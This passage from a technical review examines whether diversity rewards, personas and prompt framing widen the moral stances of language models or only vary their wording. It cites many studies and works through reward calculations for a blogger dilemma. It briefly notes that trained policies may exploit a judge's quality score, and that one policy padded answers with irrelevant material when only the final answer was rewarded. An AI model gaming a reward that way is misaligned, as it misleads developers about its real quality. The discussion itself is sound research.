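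The reward formula of Zhang and colleagues can make such a gap large because it divides the positive and negative criteria by separate totals, and the negative total is usually small. An average rubric has about two negative criteria with a combined weight of about 5, against about 47 for the positive criteria. Meeting one criterion weighted −3 therefore lowers the reward by about 0.6, as much as missing more than half of the positive weight. If the blogger's rubric has such a criterion for advice that misleads readers, and $\beta$ is 15, FlowRL's simple target would favour honest answers by thousands to one, and a policy that matched it perfectly would almost never recommend praise.

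Rubrics can also leave out considerations that would support a less common answer. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had 11 language models write their own criteria for MoReBench scenarios. Even in 100 cases chosen because the human experts seemed to have listed the most points that the models missed, the models' lists had 2.26 unique considerations for every one unique to the experts' lists. They also judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own generality requirement, and rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. The considerations missing from a rubric need not favour either side of a dilemma, but an answer that relies on one earns no credit for it.

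The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on MoReBench without a diversity-seeking method. A range of positions may still be useful to people who consult a model, but the benchmark scores each answer separately, so a model's score does not improve when it gives different users different defensible views.

### Evidence that an entropy bonus can widen opinions

No published study appears to have trained a model on a diversity reward and then counted the moral stances in its free-form answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) comes close, but its reward is for giving several perspectives within one answer. Lee and colleagues counted differences across answers, but only in mathematics.

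The best counter-evidence concerns political opinions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the usual KL penalty into two parts so that each could have its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)]$$

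where $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the base model's habits count. With $\alpha = \lambda$, this is the ordinary penalty. If a share $p$ of the people who rank two answers prefers answer $y$, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\lambda/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and the base model gives both equally often. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a common strength for the ordinary penalty, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. At $\alpha = 0.2$ they are 1,024 to 1. They match the 4 to 1 split among the people only at $\alpha = 1$. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

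The researchers tested viewpoints with 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire on economic and social issues. The statements include claims that people are divided more by class than by nationality and that one should support one's country whether it is right or wrong. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each statement, so it could vary its wording while keeping the same opinion. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researchers used multiple-choice questions only in a separate experiment on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

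The models' opinions did become more spread out. On the median statement, the ratings of the model with $\alpha$ set to twice $\lambda$ had a larger standard deviation than those of a model trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 produced a similar spread, but much less coherent text. An entropy bonus that doesn't refer to stance can therefore widen a model's range of opinions, at least if the bonus is large.

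The size of the effect is uncertain because the rating scale mixes the side a response takes with how strongly it takes that side. If 16 responses disagree and 16 strongly disagree, the standard deviation is 0.5, although all 32 are on the same side. If 30 disagree and 2 agree, the standard deviation is only 0.24, although both sides are represented. The share of responses on the less common side would be a clearer measure of stance diversity.

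Mistakes by the judge could also add to the spread. The scale has no middle option, so GPT-4o-mini had to place noncommittal responses on one side. It rated a balanced DPO response about class and nationality as disagreement, and it gave the highest agreement rating to a response at temperature 1.4 that breaks down into fragments of code and several languages. This problem is probably smaller for the entropy-bonus model, whose sample responses are more coherent, but even a coherent response can weigh both sides without taking one.

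Methods that train on the distribution of opinions can also change what a model concludes. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the split of answers in opinion surveys. The average distance from the human split was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. The model only had to choose a letter, so its wording could not vary. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), a model trained with a similar method generated an opinion that only 8% of a group held, while one trained with DPO leaned towards the opinion held by 56%. This single response shows that the minority opinion can appear, but not how often it does.

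### Three explanations for the same advice

FlowRL has no separate diversity score, so its uniform advice to the blogger can't come from a policy learning to raise such a score through differences that leave its conclusions unchanged. The policies could still have exploited the small judge's quality score, which may partly explain the shared template. To test whether a policy exploits a diversity score, researchers would need to train it with an explicit diversity reward and check whether a score that tracked the number of stances before training stops doing so as the policy learns.

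A second explanation is that the objective doesn't take stance into account. *GFlowRL* (2026), which modifies FlowRL for larger models, describes the benefit as keeping several high-reward reasoning paths, and many such paths can lead to the same recommendation. This explanation fits FlowRL best, because its objective has no term for the conclusion. Such an objective need not narrow the conclusions, since it can leave both stances in place when they earn similar rewards. Slocum and colleagues' large bonus may have worked this way.

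An experiment on moral argument gives this explanation some indirect support. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, without a diversity reward. The model argued each dilemma from five assigned ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and judged which of its own arguments were better.

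Training changed how the model argued under every framework. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and connectives such as "because" and "though" became rarer. Of the 101 features of language and layout the researchers tracked, 86% shifted in the same direction under all five frameworks. Kantian vocabulary became rarer even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, so the model did not settle on one doctrine. A reward for moral argument can therefore mostly change style. But the prompts assigned the framework, and the researchers did not count which side the model took in the training dilemmas, so its verdicts may have become less varied without the researchers noticing.

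The third explanation is that the answers converge because one recommendation is better. This is plausible in the blogger's case, because an honest review with private feedback protects the readers and may save some of the relationship with the brand, and many thoughtful people would probably suggest it. Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but they infer it from high rewards. A biased rubric would produce the same convergence, so we need evidence other than the reward to show that the recommendation is better.

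Human verdicts can provide some of that evidence. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the share of people who find an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that do. If 95% of people and all of a model's answers recommend honesty, the difference is only 0.05. If people split evenly and the model is still unanimous, the difference is 0.5, and a single correct answer is a less convincing explanation for the model's unanimity. Agreement among people doesn't prove that they are right, and on some questions a model may have good reason to side with a minority.

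Researchers could easily check for a biased reward. The benchmark's developers already have expert arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and Zhang and colleagues' judge could score both arguments in each. Where the two scores are nearly equal, the reward should do little to push FlowRL away from either conclusion. If FlowRL's answers to those cases stay divided while GRPO's become unanimous, distribution matching does preserve some variety of stance. If FlowRL's answers also become unanimous, the cause must be something other than the reward, perhaps the base model's tendencies or the way training works in practice.

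Such a test needs dilemmas on which the untrained model is divided. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to find them. It asks four models up to 15 times for a verdict on each of 2,939 everyday conflicts and calculates the entropy of the verdicts, so the wording of the explanations doesn't affect the result. The dilemmas should also rule out easy compromises like the one in all six blogger answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this with a logic solver, keeping a dilemma only if the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

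Some of the variation in an untrained model's verdicts may also be noise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed their model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. A drop in stance diversity could therefore mean that a model has become less sensitive to the order of the options, without losing any position it held consistently. To tell whether it has lost such a position, researchers would have to present each dilemma in both orders and count a minority stance only if it appears in both.

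## Does changing the persona or the framing change the stance?

A simple way to get varied answers from a language model is to ask it to speak as different people. A persona is a description of a speaker, such as a name, job, age and background, that a developer puts in the prompt. Because repeating one prompt tends to produce similar answers, developers use personas to generate training data and to simulate surveys, focus groups and users. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, draws 1,000 adult profiles from a dataset based on US census statistics to simulate users of a digital assistant. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes programs optimised to write diverse populations of personas.

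Most details in a persona's profile have no bearing on a given moral question. A nurse in Ohio and a carpenter in Texas may describe the blogger's dress in different words, but neither job implies a view on whether to praise it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* treats profile attributes as background that shapes routines and language, and explicitly not as a person's true preferences.

### Twenty voices and nineteen identical recommendations

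Suppose that twenty personas each answer the blogger dilemma once, in twenty distinct voices. Nineteen recommend an honest review and one recommends a positive one. These data are invented. Each voice makes up 1/20 of the answers, so the entropy of the personas is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, the highest possible for twenty answers. The entropy of the stances is

$$-(0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05) = 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

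Raising 2 to the power of an entropy gives an effective number of categories, which here is 20 voices but only 1.22 stances.

Personas can also change the average stance without widening the spread. The table compares this set of answers with three others, also invented.

| Who answers | Honest review | Positive review | Stance entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without a persona, twenty times | 15 | 5 | 0.81 |
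| Twenty assorted personas | 19 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Twenty personas who work in fashion marketing | 1 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Ten readers and ten marketers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The marketing personas raise the share of positive reviews from 25% to 95%, but their answers vary less than those of the model without a persona. If an experiment reports only a change in the average, readers can't tell whether the personas added a missing position or made the answers less varied, as they did here.

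The single dissenting answer among the assorted personas might be due to chance rather than the persona. If the model recommended praise 5% of the time regardless of persona, there would be a 38% chance that exactly one of twenty answers recommended it. A researcher would have to ask each persona the same question several times to tell whether the persona made a difference.

### What more varied or more detailed personas add

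Training can make personas more varied. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO, which trains a model to prefer unusual good answers, on a prompt asking for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The model had to reply in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data. They sampled 10,000 outputs per model and divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid outputs. The two trained models below learned from new answers they generated during training.

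| Model | Distinct first names | Distinct cities | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama trained with ordinary DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama trained with DivPO, rare words | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o gave 38 occupations in 10,000 valid outputs, while the DivPO model gave about 6,500. The untrained Llama model's percentages somewhat overstate its diversity, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The prompt did not ask for opinions, and the researchers counted none. The result shows that DivPO can generate thousands of different personas, but learning whether they disagree would require asking them a question.

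Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, did ask such questions. Yao gave seven models 100 contested questions that real users had put to chatbots, on topics such as religion, gender and economic systems. The prompts had five levels of detail:

- no persona;
- a job, in one sentence;
- the job plus a name, age, race, gender and location;
- all of these plus education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning;
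- the full profile plus a life story of about 150 words.

The four levels with personas described the same twenty people. To measure viewpoints, Yao had a language model extract every statement of opinion from the answers, then embedded the statements and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs. Yao also clustered similar statements and counted the clusters.

Personas affect more than tone. Adding a job increased the average distance in all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.08. Adding demographic details to the job had no consistent effect and clearly reduced the distance in three models. With equal numbers of statements, the life-story personas produced 13% to 61% more clusters than the model without a persona, and the increase was significant in six of the seven models.

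Much of what personas add could be new reasons for the same position. One of Yao's questions was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Without a persona, a model wrote that people often misinterpret assertiveness as aggression. When given a life story, it mentioned girls who speak up in class and get called bossy. The second point is more personal, but both are sympathetic to assertive women.

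Yao also asked raters to compare two answers without knowing which was which, one from a persona with only a job and one from the same persona with demographic details. Yao told them to choose the answer with the broader range of substantively different viewpoints and to ignore wording, style and biographical detail unless it introduced a new point. In 84 judgments, raters chose the job-only persona's answer 32 times and the more detailed persona's answer 24 times, and rated the two about the same 27 times.

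The raters found the job-only answer broader in 44.0% of judgments and the life-story answer broader in 27.4%. The embedding measure had given life-story answers slightly higher scores in most models. Yao suggests that the raters may have missed this gain because they ignored biographical detail, which would mean that the embedding score was partly measuring biography. But neither difference was statistically significant, and two raters of the same pair often disagreed. The raters also judged the range of views within one answer and never saw an answer without a persona, so the study doesn't show whether using twenty personas produces more positions than using none.

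Letting personas talk to one another can make their opinions less varied. Moving from no persona to a life story raised the number of opinion clusters by 46% when each persona gave one answer alone, by 82% when each continued alone for three turns, and by only 15% in three-round group discussions. On the question about assertive women, the group agreed that childhood lessons and media portrayals cause the discomfort and that exposure cures it. The comparison is imperfect because the groups had five personas and the other two conditions had twenty. The average embedding distance rose by 12% to 14% in all three conditions, so the difference would not be visible from that score alone.

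In a follow-up with one model, when the personas were told to disagree, they produced 120 opinions per question instead of 72, but the average distance between opinions fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.716. Yao suggests this happened because a rebuttal stays close to the point it rebuts. Embeddings also tend to place a claim near its negation, so some real disagreement may not have shown up in the score.

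### One approach to almost every problem

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" for the approach an adviser takes in a single reply, and distinguishes five. A Healer comforts people and a Stoic challenges them, both in ways that help them face the situation and decide for themselves. An Enabler comforts people without helping them do this, a Doomer challenges them without offering a way forward, and a Technician gives neutral, practical help.

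The researchers compared highly rated human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An LLM judge classified 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, and between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from each model. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Results from other judges showed gaps of different sizes, all in the same direction. In Olmo 3, post-training raised the share of Healer replies from 26.9% to 74.0%.

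These numbers do not measure moral positions. A Healer might tell the blogger that her doubts show how much she cares about her readers, and a Stoic might ask how much she values their trust if she would give it up for a dress, but both could recommend an honest review. The approach could still affect the verdict. When someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, a reassuring reply may well say they did not. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how often the approach changes the verdict.

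Training Olmo to imitate the human replies raised its effective number of approaches from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level. But many of the more varied replies were poor: where the human reply had challenged the poster constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. A model can thus learn to vary its approach without learning when each approach is useful. These figures don't measure whether Olmo's recommendations became more varied.

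### Do personas change moral ratings?

Numerical ratings leave no room for a change of voice, so they test more directly whether a persona affects a judgment. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and asked them to rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they calculated the effective number of ratings in use,

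$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of personas that chose rating $c$. It equals 1 if all personas agree and 5 if they use all ratings equally.

Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, about what you would get if 91% of personas chose one rating and 9% chose another. On 17 scenarios, all its personas gave the same rating. Other models used more of the scale. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.99, and CoSER-Llama-8B, a version trained for role-play, averaged 4.27.

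A wide spread in ratings does not prove that the personas caused it. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings, including those of CoSER-Llama-8B. The rest of the variance could come from other attributes or from chance. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so it is also unclear how much of the variance ideology should explain.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 100 personas to 15 models and used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. They repeated each question ten times to separate the effect of the persona from chance. Across personas, the average ratings had a standard deviation of between 0.66 and 1.04 points, depending on the model. When the same persona answered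 the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.01 points for the most stable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.3 for the least stable.

In every model, changing the persona moved the ratings by much more than chance did. This is good evidence that personas can change expressed values as well as voice. But Costa and colleagues used a low sampling temperature of 0.1 and found that ratings became much less stable at higher temperatures. The questionnaire also asks about general principles such as loyalty and purity, and two personas can rate loyalty very differently but still give the blogger the same advice.

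*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), the source of the 131 scenarios, reports an average shift of this kind. GPT-4o rated moral dilemmas on a scale where a score below 3 means the person describing the dilemma is to blame. It averaged 2.86 without a persona. Authoritarian-right personas judged most harshly and libertarian-left ones were more lenient, but the average for every group stayed below 3. A persona's political ideology can therefore have a consistent effect without changing which side a model usually takes. Individual verdicts may still have crossed the midpoint, since an average over many dilemmas may not show such changes.

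### When framing, length or format changes the answer

A model's verdict can depend strongly on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tests this by rewriting everyday conflicts while keeping the facts that matter. Small changes, such as a different location or an irrelevant extra sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% disagreement when models judged the same text again. Changing the narrative point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Other additions pushed verdicts in one direction. For example, adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted made models blame the narrator more.

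A larger effect appears in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which varies morally irrelevant details in a published insider-trading scenario. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0% of runs with some company names and 88.7% with others. If a developer used each kind of name in half the prompts, the pooled choices would have an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum, but the entropy would be 0 bits for the first kind of name and 0.51 bits for the second. The pooled figure would make the model look evenly divided, although much of the division came from the company names.

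Similarly, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their model often sided with the narrator, even when both parties to a conflict gave their own accounts. Training it on moral argument lowered the rate only from 45.3% to 44.0%. Prompts written from both sides would produce opposite verdicts, but each user would see only the one that favoured them.

The length of an answer can also affect which values a model favours. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values five small models favoured in short and long answers to everyday dilemmas. They inferred the values in short answers from the action the model chose. For long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important values first, and used the order of the arguments. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. The difference in method may explain part of the mismatch,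 but preferences in five-argument answers also correlated weakly with those in longer ones, which were measured the same way. This is evidence that the ranking of values shifts with length, but it does not show that longer answers contain a wider range of recommendations.

Output format, by contrast, can change how varied the answers are without changing the most common one. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, in ordinary text and in JSON. With JSON, the average surprise of a model's answers, given those of the other models, fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 64% of the time in JSON, up from 41% in ordinary text. Yet the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories. XML, another data format, had a similar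 effect, while asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers more varied.

Individual models could still change their answer completely. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary text but always did in JSON. Parikh's questions had no moral content, so the size of any such effect on moral verdicts is unknown. But a researcher who collects several models' replies to a dilemma in JSON could find more agreement than the same models would show in conversation.

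## What does diversity cost in quality, and which kind is cheapest?

A new persona or format usually barely changes an answer's quality score, but a different recommendation can lower it, because the quality reward may give that recommendation fewer points. If both changes raise the diversity score, training favours the one that lowers the quality score less, which will usually be the surface change. This can happen even when the diversity score detects a change of stance perfectly well, so a better embedding would not by itself solve the problem.

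### The price of a paraphrase and the price of dissent

Suppose a policy has already given the blogger several near-identical answers that advise honesty. Its next answer could repeat them, give the same advice in a new voice, or advise praise instead. Assume that either change raises the diversity score from 0.2 to 0.5. This assumption favors the answer that advises praise, since embeddings often respond more to rewording than to a change in advice. The quality score stays at 0.9 with the new voice but falls to 0.8 with the advice to praise. The table also includes a nonsense answer for comparison.

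| Answer | Quality $r$ | Diversity $d$ | $r + 0.2d$ | $r + d$ | $r \times d$ | $r + 0.2d$ if $r \ge 0.85$, otherwise $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrase in a new voice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Dissent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a diversity weight of 0.2, the paraphrase earns 0.06 more than a repeat, and the dissenting answer earns 0.04 less. With a weight of 1, both earn more than the repeat, but the paraphrase still earns 0.1 more than the dissenting answer. Changing the weight can't close that gap, because both answers receive the same bonus. To match the paraphrase, the dissenting answer would need a diversity score of 1.0 at the lower weight or 0.6 at the higher one.

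Multiplying quality by diversity penalizes a dissenting answer less than adding diversity with a small weight. The gap between the rewards for a repeated answer and a dissenting one shrinks to 0.05, and a diversity score of 0.56 for the dissenting answer would close it. But a moral judge may deduct far more than 0.1 for dissent. In the rubrics that Zhang and colleagues used, meeting a single strongly negative criterion could lower the reward by about 0.6. The dissenting answer would then receive 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.45 for the repeat.

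Ways to add diversity with little loss of quality can run out. As more answers adopt unusual voices, another one may add less to the diversity score, and at some point a different moral conclusion becomes worth the larger loss of quality. With a score based on text, that point could come very late, because there are so many ways to word the same advice.

The argument also depends on the judge. Rewording lowers quality scores a lot if the judge penalizes theatrical voices, and reversing the recommendation doesn't lower them if the judge scores both recommendations equally. A developer can measure both effects before training by restyling some answers, reversing the advice in others and comparing the quality scores.

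### What the safeguards block

DQO, Darling and DIVER combine quality and diversity in different ways, partly to stop a policy from earning a high reward with varied but bad answers.

DQO adds a weighted diversity term to the quality rewards, which Chen and colleagues divide by an empirical maximum so that the two terms have comparable scales. In their geometric explanation, each answer is a vector whose length depends on its quality and whose direction depends on its embedding. The objective is higher for groups of answers whose vectors span a larger volume. A dissenting answer with a lower quality score may point in a new direction, but its vector is shorter.

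The formula used in training also limits how much quality an answer can lose and still gain reward from diversity. In a group of four, an answer's diversity credit ranges from 0.22, for an exact copy of the other three, to 0.69, for one whose embedding is perpendicular to theirs. At a weight of 1, an answer therefore can't increase its total reward by giving up more than 0.47 of the maximum quality reward. This limit excludes nonsense as long as the quality reward covers the whole text, but DQO's policy added irrelevant material when the reward covered only the final answer.

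The same formula determines how dissimilar a dissenting answer must be to offset a loss in quality. When two answers have cosine similarity $c$, each receives a diversity credit of $\log\frac{4-c^2}{2}$. Paraphrasing one answer in a new voice, which lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.80, adds 0.08 to each credit. To match that paraphrase, a dissenting answer that loses 0.1 in quality would need a similarity of about 0.54 to the other answer, and two answers about the same dress may never be that dissimilar.

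Darling multiplies an answer's quality score by its diversity score, so a worthless answer or an exact duplicate gets no reward, and there is no weight between the two scores to tune. This only works as intended when quality scores are positive. If an answer has a quality score of −0.5, its reward is −0.5 with full diversity and 0 with none, so a poor answer would get a higher reward as a duplicate.

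DIVER caps the diversity bonus and gives it only to correct answers. The cap removes the incentive to make an already unusual solution even stranger, and the correctness condition prevents the long, wrong solutions that appeared without it. This protected accuracy in mathematics, where Hu and colleagues report an average of 43.1 on six benchmarks for the version with both diversity measures, compared with 40.7 for their GRPO baseline. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 58.8 and 55.2, respectively.

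On a moral question, the same safeguards could penalize dissent more. A developer without an answer key might give the bonus only to answers above a quality threshold, as in the table's last column. The dissenting answer then loses its bonus as well as the 0.1, and falls 0.2 behind the paraphrase. A cap would also keep it from offsetting lower quality with an exceptionally high diversity score.

All three methods change how much reward a difference earns and which answers can receive it. The embedding, classifier or word measure that supplies $d$ still determines what counts as a difference. If that measure ignores the recommendation, the stance affects the total reward only through $r$, so switching to a less favoured stance can only reduce the total.

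### What Darling and DQO cost in practice

Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama model to see whether Darling has to give up quality for variety. The win rate below comes from the same length-corrected GPT-4o comparisons as before, and the same classifier counted the distinct answers. The "unlikeliness" method gives more reward to answers the policy rarely produces.

| Training | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
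|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | n/a | n/a |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Among the 8B models other than Darling, each gain in distinct answers came with a lower win rate. Darling beat the other trained models on both measures, but it also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the quality-only model in the table kept. Removing that division from the quality-only training raised its win rate to 52.6%, so this change alone could account for 3.8 points of Darling's 6.4-point lead. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the same change raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, close to Darling's 68.8%. Removing the division barely affected variety.

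The diversity reward itself therefore seems to have improved quality slightly, or at least not harmed it. It may have lowered quality slightly on a set of hard prompts, where Darling won 31.1% of comparisons and quality-only training won 33.9%, but the error ranges overlap.

Li and colleagues also replaced the product with a sum, after rescaling both terms to the same mean and spread. The sum gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 55.2% and 5.49 for the product, but was marginally ahead on creative writing. The earlier comparison with a reward for unusual word sequences showed that changing the diversity measure mattered much more. For a developer who wants more stances, what the diversity term counts probably matters more than how the terms are combined.

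Diversity may also reduce quality unusually little in creative writing, because judges there value originality. Compared with similarly ranked models, the 8B Darling model did best on criteria such as being interesting and avoiding cliché. A judge of moral advice may have no reason to reward an unusual recommendation. In mathematics, diversity can improve quality by helping the model find solutions during training. Darling raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 points in a 4B model and 1.9 points in a 14B model. It raised the chance of at least one correct solution in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

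Chen and colleagues measured how DQO's results change with the diversity weight $\alpha$. They measured quality by a reward model's score on general instructions and by the percentage of problems solved in school mathematics. They measured variety as the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten answers.

| $\alpha$ | Instructions: variety | One answer | Best of ten | Mathematics: variety | One answer | Best of ten |
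|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 74.6 | 89.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| 5.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.62 | 77.7 | 93.3 |

On instructions, a diversity weight of 2 made the wording much more varied but somewhat lowered the score per answer. On mathematics, even a weight of 5 did not visibly lower quality. The small differences on instructions are unreliable, though, because the same paper reports two sets of single-answer scores for weights of 1 and 2. One set is 5.92 and 5.42. The other is 6.56 and 6.41, and both of those scores would beat the quality-only model.

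A large enough push for diversity lowers quality. Chen and colleagues strengthened the diversity term by cutting the weight of the identity matrix in its formula to a tenth. At $\alpha = 1$, this raised the variety score on instructions to 0.96 and lowered the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. At $\alpha = 2$, it lowered mathematics accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%.

These figures give the price of varied wording, not of a second moral position.

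### Does the trade-off come from the way we measure it?

An entropy-based method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison scored only 4.71 on instructions but 77.0% on mathematics, slightly above quality-only training. The same technique can apparently lower quality on one task but not on another. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* that the apparent conflict between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly.

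They sorted prompts into eight categories and specified what should vary in each. Answers to a factual question with one right answer should not vary, answers to a mathematics problem should use different strategies, and answers to a request for advice or opinions should express different views. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash for five answers to each of 300 prompts. LLM judges grouped the answers according to what should vary in that category and counted the groups. The judges agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of pairs, about as often as the two human labellers agreed with each other.

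A general instruction to answer differently produced about two different answers to each factual question with only one right answer. Instructions that specified what should vary avoided this and produced significantly more variety than general instructions on requests for advice or opinions.

Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between variety of vocabulary and a reward model's scores. The trade-off nearly disappeared when they instead compared the number of meaningfully different answers with a checklist score. For that score, an LLM judge listed three to five qualities that a good answer to the prompt should have, then rated each answer from 1 to 5.

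Jain and colleagues' point about definitions applies to moral questions, where a diversity measure should count positions if positions are what the developer wants. Their finding of almost no trade-off between diversity and quality is harder to apply there. They changed both measures at once, so their comparison doesn't show whether the new diversity measure or the new quality measure nearly eliminated the trade-off. They also averaged over six kinds of task, including riddles and imaginary dice rolls. Their example of a request for advice asks for a good Mother's Day gift, and choosing between flowers and a book doesn't involve a conflict of moral principles.

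More importantly, they changed only the prompts and didn't train any models. A model can write a good case for praising the dress when someone asks for another view, but training may still make that answer rare when nobody asks. A drop of a tenth of the quality range is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That looks minor on a graph, but a reward gap of that size can be enough to make a stance rare.

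### Counting only the good answers

A model can also stay diverse because it has learned less. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept an average of 93% of the base model's embedding diversity. But they solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on one attempt, while the fully post-trained reasoning model solved 93%. Their stories beat the base model's in about half of comparisons, while the fully post-trained models' stories did so in more than 97%.

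In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that only variety among good answers is useful. They gave models 108 programming tasks that described an input but left open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. One version of their diversity score divides the number of distinct valid programs by the number generated.

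Suppose 8 of 32 programs are valid before training, and 6 of those are distinct. After training, 24 are valid, and 9 of those are distinct. The score rises from 0.19 to 0.28, even though the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 75% to 38%.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher on diversity among good programs than models trained only by imitation. Their valid programs, compared only with each other, were about 3.1 standard deviations less diverse. They produced more repeats, but so many more working programs that a user would still get a wider choice. In creative writing, where an LLM judged quality and similarity, reinforcement learning also scored higher on the combined measure.

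For moral advice, it makes sense to exclude answers that are incoherent or ignore the question. In the programming experiment, a program could pass the validity test whatever it computed, so the test didn't favour any particular output. But a moral rubric that penalises answers advising praise could classify all of them as bad, and the remaining good answers would then agree only because the rubric had excluded the others.

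A graded score has the same difficulty. For stories, Shypula and colleagues multiply the quality scores of two texts by their dissimilarity:

$$d(y_1,y_2) = V(y_1)\,V(y_2)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(y_1,y_2)\bigr)$$

In the blogger's case, two honest answers with quality scores of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.8 would contribute 0.162. An honest answer scoring 0.9 and a dissenting one scoring 0.6, with a similarity of 0.7, would also contribute 0.162, so the disagreement would earn no more than the paraphrase.

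### When the scorer favours a stance

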